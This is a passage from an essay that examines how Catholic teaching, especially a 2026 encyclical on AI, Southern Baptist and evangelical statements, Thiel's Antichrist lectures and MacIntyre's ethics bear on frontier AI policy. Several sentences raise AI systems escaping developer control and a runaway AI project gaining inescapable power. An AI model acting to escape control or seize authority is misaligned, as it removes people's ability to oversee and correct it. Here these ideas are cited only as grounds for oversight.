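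The principle is weakened by the fact that dirty air and a ruined landscape also harm people and the places they have inherited, so the line between human nature and its surroundings is less sharp than it looks. Financial and political interests probably explain part of the record as well. Energy companies had money and allies in the Republican Party, while no industry depended on cloning children. AI companies now have more money than the energy companies did, so AI tests whether conservatives who opposed cloning on principle will hold to that principle when it means opposing a wealthy industry.

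## What does Catholic social teaching allow and forbid?

As Kass did with cloning, the Catholic Church asks whether AI's purposes are worthy as well as whether it is safe. Its fullest answer is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal papal letter on doctrine, about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution.

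### What Leo XIII did about factories

By 1891 factories had been changing Europe for about a century, and Leo XIII did not ask anyone to close them. He defended private property at length and called the socialist plan to abolish it unjust, partly because it would deprive workers of the chance to save and buy land. But he also wrote that a few very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". He partly blamed the abolition of the old craft guilds, which had left workers to face their employers alone. This complaint is conservative because it faults reformers for removing an intermediate institution without replacing it.

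Leo XIII asked employers not to overwork people or treat them as slaves, and to pay a wage that could support a frugal worker. He denied that consent made bad terms just, because a worker who accepts them out of fear of something worse is a victim of injustice. He wanted the law to protect Sunday rest and to keep children out of workshops until they were old enough, and he defended workers' right to form associations. But he thought the state should step in only when a harm can't be prevented in any other way, and that its laws should go no further than the remedy requires.

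Leo XIV drew the parallel himself when he introduced his encyclical on 25 May. His speech, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), called AI a transformation of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences. The precedent supports accepting a new technology and regulating it, and a Catholic supporter of AI can fairly cite it.

Leo XIII could wait because a law could stop most of the harms he described. A government can take children out of a mine the week after it passes a statute, but it may have no such remedy for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

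Leo XIII also assumed that capital and labour need each other. A union can bargain because the factory stops without its members. If AI did most paid work, workers would lose that power, and a decent wage would no longer be the main issue. Replacing wages with government payments would not fully satisfy the Church, because John Paul II taught in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that people develop as human beings through their work. People who lose their work therefore lose more than income.

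### The groundwork in *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. Most of the note is about the difference between human and artificial intelligence. Engineers call a machine intelligent when it performs certain tasks well, but *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among other people and seeks the truth. It therefore describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

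The distinction matters in practice because people who treat the two kinds of intelligence as equivalent may begin to value one another by the work each can do. By that measure, an old man with dementia would be worth less than a good chatbot. The departments also warned against presenting an AI system as a person, worried about the power of a few companies, and called autonomous weapons a cause for grave ethical concern. They noted that some researchers fear AI could threaten humanity's survival, and said the danger deserves serious attention.

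### The principles

Leo XIV judges AI by six principles from earlier Catholic teaching. The first is human dignity, which every person has because God made them, regardless of ability. Conti fears superintelligence partly because he thinks being surpassed in creative and intellectual work itself degrades people. Because the Catholic view doesn't base dignity on ability, it implies that a machine that outperformed everyone would not reduce human dignity, though what people did with the machine still might.

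The common good means the social conditions that let people and groups flourish, so growth could raise total wealth and still damage it. The universal destination of goods means that God intended the earth's goods for everybody. Owners may keep private property, but they have duties to others in how they use it. John Paul II extended the idea in 1991, when he wrote that know-how and technology had become a form of ownership no less important than land. His reasoning extends easily to AI models and the computers that run them.

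Solidarity is a lasting commitment to the good of others, especially the poor. Social justice concerns whether a society's arrangements let people get what they are due. The remaining principle, subsidiarity, holds that larger bodies should not take over the work of families and towns. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, when the main threat was the totalitarian state.

These principles can conflict. A government that distributes AI services to everyone may serve solidarity while weakening the parish or local school that used to do the same work. Catholic teaching doesn't strictly rank the principles, so applying them takes judgement, and Catholics who accept all of them can still disagree about a particular law.

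### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV holds that technology is neither evil in itself nor neutral. This rules out both rejecting AI merely because it is new or artificial and defending a tool as harmless until somebody misuses it. Francis had written in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, that technical products shape how people live and favour the interests of some groups over others. On this view, a chatbot designed to keep a lonely teenager talking has a moral character before the teenager types anything.

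In paragraph 90, Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. The builders of Babel wanted a tower that would reach heaven and make a name for them. Nehemiah returned to a ruined Jerusalem and organised its people to rebuild the walls. In the Bible's account, priests, goldsmiths and merchants each repaired a stretch, and several worked opposite their own houses. At the launch, Leo compared this to northern Peru after the 2017 floods, where he learned that rebuilding includes repairing bonds and restoring trust. He added that the walls do not justify shutting anyone out, which counts against nationalist uses of the image.

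Both groups were building something large, but they differed in who took part and for what purpose. Few people outside a handful of companies have any say in frontier AI, which makes it look more like Babel. Supporters of frontier AI could reply that thousands of firms and millions of users are building on the models. Those firms and users do help spread the technology, but they do not choose what the next model will be able to do.

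In paragraphs 92 to 94, Leo discusses what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating nature and people as material to control and make efficient. Someone with this habit asks how to automate a nursing home before asking what the residents need. In paragraphs 95 and 96, Leo discusses private control of computing power. This concern follows from the universal destination of goods, because the owners of a resource that everyone comes to need can set terms for everyone else.

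In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" and poorly understood. Developers choose a training method and a huge body of data, and the model's abilities develop during training, sometimes to the developers' surprise. In ordinary software, developers would write those abilities line by line. The difference weakens the comparison with a factory machine, whose designer can usually explain what each part does.

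In the next paragraph Leo says that the systems have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, don't grow through relationships, and don't know love or friendship from the inside. Some philosophers think it's an open question whether machines can have experiences, and would want to know how anyone could establish that these systems don't. The Church bases its answer on a view of what a person is, not on tests of behaviour, so a model that seemed more human would not change it. People who don't share that view will need another argument, and Leo offered one in October.

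### Disarming AI, and how fast to go

Leo XIV's most quoted demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI be "disarmed". He meant that it should be freed from the ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He said at the launch that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which he thinks should serve everyone, and recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

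The comparison with nuclear technology supports more than one policy. The Church accepts nuclear power stations and wants nuclear weapons abolished, which suggests permitting AI and forbidding its worst uses. But under the nuclear treaties, inspectors also track uranium and enrichment plants, because a country that can make reactor fuel is partway to making a bomb. A government that followed this model would inspect the training of powerful AI systems as well as their use. Francis went further in 2019 and called even the possession of nuclear weapons immoral. A future pope could conceivably say the same of some kind of AI, though Leo has not.

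Some news reports, but not all, presented the encyclical as a call to slow AI down. The Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) that Leo called for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit. Leo did not ask for a slowdown in his launch speech. He told his listeners not to fear AI and said that disarming it was not enough because "we must build". In August he told a meeting of Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", according to the text released by the Vatican (2026).

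His October audience is stronger evidence. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, the Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, whose chairman, Max Tegmark, attended. The institute had sponsored a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Leo thanked the participants for their proposals and said too little was being done, but in his five points he did not call for pausing AI development or banning superintelligence. The only ban he urged was on lethal autonomous weapons.

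Reports that made a slowdown Leo's central demand therefore emphasized it more than he has. Still, one of his October remarks would slow companies down if they took it seriously. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Leo had already described the frontier companies' systems as poorly understood in paragraph 98, so the remark directly challenges them. It does not address what to do when a company offers some reliability and some power.

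Catholics who want more restraint can also draw on *Laudato si'*. Francis wrote that if a project might do serious and irreversible damage, authorities should halt or change it even without conclusive proof of harm, and its promoters should have to show that it is safe. This is close to the strong precaution that Sunstein attacks. The Church's 2004 *Compendium* of its social doctrine is milder and recommends provisional, proportionate decisions that authorities revise as they learn more. Both passages are mainly about health and the environment. A Catholic can argue that the reasoning extends to AI, but can't claim that the Church already requires AI companies to show that their systems are safe.

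### What Leo asks of governments and firms

Leo gave his clearest list of demands on 30 October, in the address that the Vatican's website titles in Italian. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, tied each of his points to paragraphs of the encyclical:

| Subject | Leo's request | Paragraphs he cites |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of AI | Guide them, change them and, when necessary, reject them | 97, 104 |
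| Force and freedom | Keep informed, responsible human oversight of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force; move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons | 110, 198–200 |
| Benefits | Give everyone, and the neediest above all, access to care, knowledge, tools and opportunities | 71–72, 161 |
| Institutions | Build effective international bodies to protect the global common good | 64 |
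| Accountability | Set shared standards, provide independent oversight and make remedies available for harm | 105, 107 |

In August, Leo spoke to the legislators and quoted the encyclical's demand for "robust legal frameworks" and a political system "that does not abdicate its responsibility". He also asked them to protect privacy and shield users from exploitation. Companies that want to meet his standard must let outsiders examine and sometimes challenge their decisions, so a voluntary safety policy that only the company that wrote it can enforce would fall short.

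The list does not limit the size of a model or specify how a licensing agency should be designed. Legislators could satisfy much of it by requiring testing by outside evaluators and setting clear rules on liability, or they could go as far as requiring approval before release. They could not treat the absence of law as a neutral starting point, as some advocates of waiting do.

Leo asks for oversight that is effective and informed. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is technically in control but does not provide that kind of oversight. The same standard could apply to a border official or a judge who follows a risk score without knowing how the system produced it. Leo warned that a person on a target list or in a border database risks becoming a mere data point.

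### Who answers for a machine?

In October Leo also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He warned that this could leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity" (English text reprinted in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, attended the meeting and endorsed all five of Leo's points.

Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. Companies have it, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued in their own names. If an AI agent had it too, a family ruined by the agent's financial advice might have to sue the agent, which might own nothing, while the firms that built and deployed it both denied responsibility. People who reject Leo's account of what machines lack can still use this argument against AI personhood, because it would hold even if nobody knew whether machines could suffer.

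A defender of AI personhood could answer that lawmakers might require each system to carry insurance, or might keep its maker liable as well. Either rule would address the problem that an AI system has no money of its own to pay damages, but it would also remove much of a company's reason for wanting its product to be a legal person. Leo's objection is strongest against forms of personhood that would shift blame away from people, which are also the forms companies would gain most from.

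His argument also counts against building AI systems whose actions nobody can explain, because it is hard to decide whether the developer, the buyer or the user is at fault for what such a system does. A company that wants clear human responsibility therefore has a reason to build models it can inspect, even if they are less capable.

### Subsidiarity from the parish to the world

American conservatives usually cite subsidiarity against the federal government, but applied to AI, it also raises questions about companies. If a school hands its marking, tutoring and eventually its choice of lessons to one vendor, a distant organisation has taken over work that teachers and parents could do themselves. The school loses the ability to do that work, even though it signed the contract willingly.

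In August, Leo also wanted independent oversight of AI systems so that "no single ideology or interest" dictates their values, the National Catholic Reporter wrote. He worried that poorer nations would come to depend on richer ones. A diocese in Kenya that relies on an American chatbot for religious instruction faces both problems.

Under subsidiarity, a larger body should take on the tasks that smaller ones can't perform and help them with their own. A town can judge whether an AI tutor suits its pupils, but it can't test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. That work needs secret information and scarce experts, so it belongs to a national government or an alliance of governments. The national government might then help the town by publishing its results in terms a school board can use.

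This reasoning can be used to defend federal preemption on frontier model testing. It is harder to apply to rules about classrooms or children's chatbots, where a state or a family can act effectively. A federal law that removes state rules without replacing them is the hardest to defend, because the federal government has then taken over a task without doing it.

Leo applies the same reasoning above the national level, which conflicts with the national conservatives' 2022 statement opposing the transfer of elected governments' authority to supranational bodies. John XXIII had already called for a worldwide public authority in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), and Benedict XVI repeated the call in 2009. But John XXIII also wrote that subsidiarity must govern such an authority, which should deal with problems too large for individual states and leave the rest to them.

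That reply answers part of the objection. If a dangerous system in one country can harm every other, no nation can protect itself through its own laws alone, and an agreement on inspection fits subsidiarity well. An international agency that told Polish or American schools what their chatbots may teach would violate subsidiarity. National conservatives can still doubt that a body created for inspection would stay out of decisions about teaching. Leo has not said how to prevent this, and a Catholic who shares the worry could ask for a treaty with narrow powers and a right to withdraw.

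### How conservatives received it

Many of Nicastro's Skeptics welcomed the encyclical, which gave them a respected statement of their own fears that did not come from the left. They do not fully agree with Leo, however. Many want their own government to restrain American companies but would not trust an international institution to do it.

Catholics who favour free markets have long disagreed with papal teaching on economics. In 1961 William F. Buckley's *National Review* responded to John XXIII's *Mater et Magistra* with the joke "Mater si, magistra no", meaning that the Church was a mother but not a teacher. George Weigel, John Paul II's biographer, complained in 2009 that the call for a world political authority in Benedict XVI's encyclical was the work of Vatican officials and fit poorly with the better parts of the text. Anyone who dislikes *Magnifica Humanitas* can make the same two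 complaints, about economics and about global institutions.

The economic complaint is that a pope who sets the common good against profit may delay the benefits he wants the poor to have, because profit attracts the investment that makes AI better and cheaper. Firms already offer free chatbots in poor countries. Michael Novak, a Catholic theologian at the American Enterprise Institute, made the general version of this argument for much of his career. Free-market Catholics can also quote John Paul II, who accepted in 1991 that profit is a legitimate sign that a business is working well.

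Leo can accept most of that. John Paul II also wanted markets to operate within a strong legal framework, and he wrote that some human needs lie outside the market. Free access to a chatbot gives a farmer in Peru useful advice about crops but no influence over the company, which might later raise the price or collect his data. The critics are right that Leo doesn't explain how to pay for frontier research, including models that need billions of dollars of computing power, if profit matters less.

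Hayek raised a deeper objection to one of the six principles, social justice. He thought the term had no meaning in a market, because nobody distributes the results and so nobody can distribute them unjustly. This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for a market of many small traders. When a few companies decide who gets access to a powerful model, and on what terms, particular people are distributing something, and others can ask whether they do it fairly. Hayek's followers might call for more competitors, which would reduce the concentration of power that worries Leo but probably speed up the race.

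The Church expects Catholics to take a pope's teaching, including this encyclical, seriously even when it is not infallible, but it distinguishes moral principles from practical judgements about how to apply them. Leo said at the encyclical's launch that "we do not possess technical answers". A Catholic investor may therefore remain in good standing while doubting that a particular international agency would work. He would find it much harder to dismiss the principle that AI must serve everyone, or to treat human responsibility for killing as a technical detail.

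### A conditional permission

Catholic moral theology separates acts that are always wrong from acts whose morality depends on their purpose and circumstances. Leo holds that handing a machine the decision to kill is always wrong, as Francis did earlier in a speech to the G7 governments. Training a frontier model is the second kind of act, because nothing in Leo's argument makes it wrong in itself to build a system more capable than the last one. He has also spoken warmly of engineers whose technologies could relieve immense suffering.

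The permission comes with conditions. The builders need a purpose beyond winning a race. The more harm a system could cause, the better they must be able to foresee and control what it does, and independent people must be able to check that they can. Someone identifiable must answer for any damage. The benefits should reach people who can't pay much, and families, schools and poorer nations should remain able to run their own affairs.

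A developer of a medical model could meet these conditions with ordinary effort, but frontier companies have a harder time. Their own employees warned in July about losing control of the systems, and a Catholic who believes that warning has to conclude that the condition about control is in danger of not being met. Such a person could still support frontier research under outside inspection if the developers were ready to stop when inspectors found that nobody understood a system well enough.

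Acceleration doesn't fit the teaching. A Catholic politician could try to defend it as a practical judgement that markets and courts will hold companies to account better than regulators would. But that politician would have to show how an injured person could find out what went wrong inside a private laboratory, and who could intervene before an irreversible harm. A politician who can't answer those questions disagrees with Leo about the principle of accountability, not just the means.

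## What do other religious communities conclude?

The Catholic Church has set out its teaching on AI in an encyclical, but American evangelicals (Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and personal conversion) have no office that could issue one. They state their views through denominational votes, associations of churches and open letters, which don't carry equal weight. A vote of delegates is fairly good evidence of what a denomination's active members believe, while a pastor who signs an open letter speaks only for himself, even if he includes his title.

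### What Southern Baptists have adopted

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took a formal position on AI early. In June 2023 its delegates passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. Richard Land, who led the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) until 2013, wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that they approved it overwhelmingly. He explained that resolutions don't bind Southern Baptists but are a serious sign of where the consensus lies.

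The messengers called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment", because humanity is the crowning achievement of God's creation. They wanted human dignity at the centre of any regulation, because people bear God's image and so have value whatever they contribute to society. They also asked people who use AI not to deceive others or exploit them for unjust gain or power, since Christians must love their neighbours as themselves.

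The messengers also said that Baptists should shape AI before it affects their churches and communities, not just respond afterwards. This fits badly with the Heritage Foundation's advice to resist acting first. But the resolution doesn't limit what companies may build or call for tests or a pause, so a senator could vote for it whether they wanted to license every frontier model or thought existing law was enough.

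In 2019 the ERLC published an evangelical statement of principles, signed by more than 70 leaders, that is more specific than the 2023 resolution but has less authority. The resolution cites the statement without adopting its twelve articles, which the commission reprinted in *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches. The signatories wanted human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, because they believed only people can bear moral responsibility. They thought the public should help make AI policy and that developers and governments should not set the norms by themselves. They also held that no AI, however advanced, should ever receive governing authority, which they believed God gave to human beings alone.

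Southern Baptists did not update their position in 2026. Messengers adopted eleven resolutions in Orlando that June, as Religion News Service reported in *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (2026), but none of the eleven in *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about building or limiting AI. The closest one defended gathering for worship in person. Denominational leaders released a separate statement the same month, meant to guide ministers who use AI, which Waggoner described in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings* (2026).

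One of the Orlando resolutions has an awkward implication for Baptists who support rapid AI development. It opposes assisted suicide partly because "so-called safeguards are often temporary", and it cites Canada and the Netherlands as countries where the limits have widened. The messengers blamed the widening on a mistaken view of the person, so their reasoning doesn't automatically apply to AI. But someone who expects medical safeguards to erode under pressure should at least ask why AI safeguards would last, when the companies under pressure to weaken them have far more money. Conti makes a very similar objection to promises of future guardrails.

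### Letters to Washington

The evangelical statement that bears most directly on frontier AI is an open letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Two ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, led the effort. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* noted that Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore served on the evangelical board of his first campaign. Fox News counted 18 signatories when the letter came out, and others have signed since. Doug Clay signed as general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, but his signature doesn't mean its churches voted to endorse the letter.

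The signatories want the United States to win the AI race, write that "there is no alternative", and don't want AI to slow down. But they also say that winning does not justify everything. They want America to quickly develop powerful tools for medicine and other practical uses, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that "nobody knows how to control". They ask Trump to set up an advisory council, or use an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They argue that religious people should be on it because religion is a kind of wisdom built up over centuries, and nearly all religious traditions warn against a world without work or guardrails.

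This is close to a Burkean argument. The two demands are compatible if "winning" means having the best tools, but they conflict if the race is to build superintelligence, as several of the companies say it is. The signatories would then have to decide whether America should stop while it didn't know how to control such a machine, even if China might continue. The letter doesn't address this choice. The ban it proposes is also conditional. If engineers found a reliable way to control a superintelligent machine, only the less definite worries about work and "spiritual implications" would remain.

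A month later, on 23 June 2025, a different group of religious leaders, the coalition Logos & Sofia (2025), wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. The National Association of Evangelicals joined as an organisation, which gives the letter more weight than individual signatures would, though less than a vote of the association's member churches. The association reasoned that people can use AI for good or evil, that even good uses have unintended consequences, and that federal and state governments both have a part in protecting citizens from harm. This reasoning supports keeping the power to regulate AI but doesn't imply that any particular model should not be built.

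By the autumn of 2026, the evangelical press was discussing the AI industry's own warnings. Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, an essay for Christianity Today, asked why nobody cared that the heads of leading AI companies thought their systems were almost beyond human control. (He is a former head of the ERLC and is not the Moore who wrote to Trump.) In Britain, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reported more doubt among Christian scientists. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction was overblown but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. All three were giving personal opinions.

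### Dominion and idolatry

Evangelicals who disagree about AI often start from the same chapters of Genesis, in which God tells the first humans to fill the earth and subdue it, and puts them in a garden to cultivate and keep it. Theologians call this the cultural mandate, or dominion. On this view, people who invent things are doing what God made them for, so the 2019 signatories called the right use of AI an act of obedience. They expected it to relieve suffering and described AI-related advances in medicine as a form of God's grace. Someone who believes this can't assume that refusing to invent is safe, because neglecting the mandate would also be a failure.

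Two prohibitions support the opposite conclusion. The first is the ban on idolatry, which is giving human creations the trust or worship that belongs to God. Psalm 115 adds that people who make or trust in idols come to resemble them. *Image and Artifact*, a statement of affirmations and denials, attributes the danger to people, who may treat a machine as a god although it can never become one. The *Oxford Open Letter on AI* by OCTAI, a group of Oxford theologians and AI specialists, similarly denies AI systems "divine-like status" and has been signed by 97 individuals.

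The other prohibition is on remaking human beings. If God designed human nature, people may heal it but not replace it with something of their own. The 2019 signatories welcomed AI in medicine but rejected the view that it is a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings", and *Image and Artifact* calls the hope of uploading minds or merging with machines a parody of the gospel. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel similarly charges that AI has revived an ancient urge "to play God", according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. Several of the British Christians compared AI to the Tower of Babel.

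These doctrines are easy to apply at the extremes. Dominion supports building a model that finds a new antibiotic, and neither prohibition counts against it. A project to replace mortal human beings with digital copies violates both prohibitions. Superintelligence is harder to judge because it could be presented as the greatest tool anyone has made or as a rival to its makers.

The prohibition on idolatry is of limited help in deciding whether to endorse frontier AI development, because it concerns how people regard a machine, and a believer could build a superintelligent one without worshipping it. *Image and Artifact* warns against giving a machine either the fear or the hope that belongs to God, so an evangelical who is terrified of AI may be breaking the same commandment as an investor who expects AI to abolish death.

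The belief in dominion sets the more useful limit. The 2019 signatories held that God entrusted stewardship solely to human beings, and that nobody may use technology to usurp it. People who let a machine govern the world would be giving up the task that justified building it. The limit applies to authority rather than ability, since the same signatories accepted that AI would "far surpass many human abilities". A system that designs better drugs than any chemist is permissible if people can still overrule it. If nobody could, it would have taken authority whether or not anyone had voted to hand it over. An evangelical who believes in dominion therefore has a religious reason to insist that people be able to control AI before it becomes more capable, as the letter to Trump recommends.

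Some Christians think that superintelligence cannot exist. David Watts, one of the British scientists, called the belief in its inevitability a myth based on materialism. But whether a machine has a mind matters much less for its safety than for how people should treat it. A machine without a soul could still crash a power grid, and the 2019 signatories expected AI to outperform people even though they denied that it could have moral agency.

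### Jewish, Muslim and Latter-day Saint statements

Outside evangelicalism, a Jewish and a Muslim body have joined a Catholic initiative. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and other partners. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed it in January 2023. The signatories want developers to make AI transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. The commitments are voluntary and do not limit what models can do, so they are compatible with building frontier AI quickly. Neither organisation can bind Jews or Muslims in general, because neither religion has a central authority.

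The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published AI principles in 2024, but they govern the church's own use of the technology and contain no requests to developers or governments. One of its members, Ben Christensen, later signed the letter to Trump as an individual. His signature, like those of the Catholic and Anglican signatories, does not represent the position of a church.

### Thiel's warning about the Antichrist

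Peter Thiel, the technology investor who signed the national conservatives' statement, has a Christian argument against the people who want to restrain AI. According to Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), Thiel presented it in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated the series in Rome in March 2026. Recordings of the San Francisco lectures leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures surprisingly libertarian.

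Thiel accepts that technology could destroy the world, whether through nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change or AI. He calls this Armageddon. Frightened people will want protection, and since these dangers cross borders, they may conclude that only a world government can provide it. The Christian magazine Seen & Unseen notes that he cites *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose makers wanted nations to unite in response to the atomic bomb. But Thiel argues that a government strong enough to stop dangerous research everywhere would be an inescapable tyranny. He identifies it with the Antichrist, the deceiver who Christians have traditionally expected will rule before the end of the world. In a 2024 interview he said that such a figure would take power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

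Thiel's biblical basis is a verse in the First Letter to the Thessalonians, where Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly when people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel also relies on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian. Lichtenberg reports that Thiel describes climate activists such as Greta Thunberg and AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires".

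Thiel's latest essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, written with Sam Wolfe for First Things, never discusses regulating AI, although Lichtenberg presents it as an attack on regulators. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times, and that he distrusted the theologian Hans Küng's plan for a global ethic. Thiel makes his case against AI regulation in lectures and interviews.

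Much of that case doesn't depend on the Bible. A worldwide ban with inspectors in every country would concentrate power, and an atheist could fear it for the same reason. The theology adds a reason to be suspicious when the promise of safety is most attractive. That also makes the argument hard to test, because an honest official with good evidence of danger would look just like the deceiver. Lichtenberg objects that nobody can discuss regulation in good faith with a person who considers the regulators servants of the Antichrist.

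### How theologians have answered

The response in Rome was hostile. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". *Termites*, an online essay, quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro complaining that on Thiel's reasoning any attempt to regulate AI prepares for the Antichrist's reign. Some American Christians were more sympathetic. A commentator in The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026) thought Thiel was wrong about some things but declined to side with the protesters outside his lectures.

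The most developed reply came from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver. According to *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow, 2026), Palaver introduced Thiel to the ideas of the German jurist Carl Schmitt decades ago. Schmitt was fascinated by the *katechon*, a mysterious figure in the Second Letter to the Thessalonians who holds back the "lawless one". He took it to be a Christian empire that prevents a single world order. Two arguments in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025) apply to AI, although Palaver was not writing about it.

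Palaver argues that a restrainer (*katechon*) also promises peace and security, so Paul's warning covers strong nations as well as world governments. In 2024 a council chaired by the Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill declared the invasion of Ukraine a holy war and called Russia a *katechon*. Palaver grants that Thiel sees how easily the restrainer could turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still puts too much hope in political power. An American who wants his country to build superintelligence first, to protect the world from tyranny, is open to the same criticism.

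He also thinks people have an alternative to rival empires and a centralised world state. He prefers what Pope Francis called a polyhedron, in which nations keep their individuality but accept limits on their sovereignty. For AI, this resembles the narrow inspection treaty that fits subsidiarity. Thiel might share the national conservatives' doubt that inspection powers would stay narrow, but that is little reason to oppose a state or national law that requires testing. Thiel doesn't seem to reject all international cooperation, since he called for "balanced globalization" in an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

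Solovyov's story also supports Thiel less than he suggests. The Antichrist offers each church something it has long wanted, and most Christians accept. A monk, Elder John, exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ. The test is a person's faith, which a policy on treaties or technology can't settle. The Antichrist's best-selling book is called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*. A suspicious reader could link its promise of peace to the regulators and its promise of prosperity to the AI companies.

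The fear of a single world ruler counts against AI developers too, since the runaway AI project Bostrom describes would gain the inescapable power Thiel fears, without needing a treaty or an election. Thiel's argument therefore can't justify acceleration unless he shows that regulation is more likely than AI development to lead to tyranny. According to Arc, a magazine of religion and politics, his lectures amount to saying that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like him. Thiel's investments are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

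Southern Baptists have a further reason not to base policy on prophecy. Their 2023 resolution quotes their confession of faith, which says that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way". If so, neither regulators nor inventors can change when the end comes, and Christians have to judge a law on AI by what it would do for their neighbours.

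## Can AI be developed without weakening families, schools and towns?

Communitarians also ask what AI would do for people's neighbours, but they worry most about the institutions that teach people to be good neighbours. Even if people kept control of every AI system, AI could take over so much of what families, schools and towns do that people stopped needing them. A communitarian who endorses frontier AI development has to explain which tasks these institutions can safely hand over and how the institutions would keep the rest.

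### What a student essay is for

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagined paying a clever child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. A child who cares only about the sweets has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to value things that only games like chess can give, such as a particular kind of analytical skill. Cheating would then defeat the purpose of playing. MacIntyre called such rewards the internal goods of a practice, meaning a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Farming, music and historical research are also practices. Beginners have to listen to criticism, give better practitioners their due and risk failure, so taking part in a practice teaches honesty, justice and courage, which people don't learn by merely receiving its product.

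A professor assigns an essay on Thomas Hobbes so that the student gains something by writing it, and a student who has a chatbot write the essay misses that gain. Conti regrets the end of the homework essay and adds in Compact that students also lose the chance to have a specialist assess their considered thinking. He worries about machine translation for the same reason. It gives experienced scholars more to read, but young people who never find it efficient to learn a language will miss the training that formed those scholars.

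On MacIntyre's account, chatbots would deserve only part of the blame. He thought practices need institutions, but that institutions such as universities also pursue money and status and tend to corrupt the practices they house. Many students wrote essays only for the grade long before ChatGPT. But the child in MacIntyre's chess example also started out playing for sweets. A reluctant student who gets the grade by using a chatbot skips the work they might have come to care about.

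Experiments on tutoring suggest that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how the tool is designed. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising maths. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and a third had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while the hinting version did little or no harm.

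Gregory Kestin and colleagues report a clearer benefit in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor built around good teaching methods. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

Both experiments were short, used models that are now several generations old, and covered subjects with right answers. Neither measured whether students became more patient or more honest. Still, the results fit MacIntyre's argument quite well. A tutor that makes students do the work leaves the practice intact, so a follower of MacIntyre could support using it in schools and still object to one that gives students the answers.

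### The AEI council and its report

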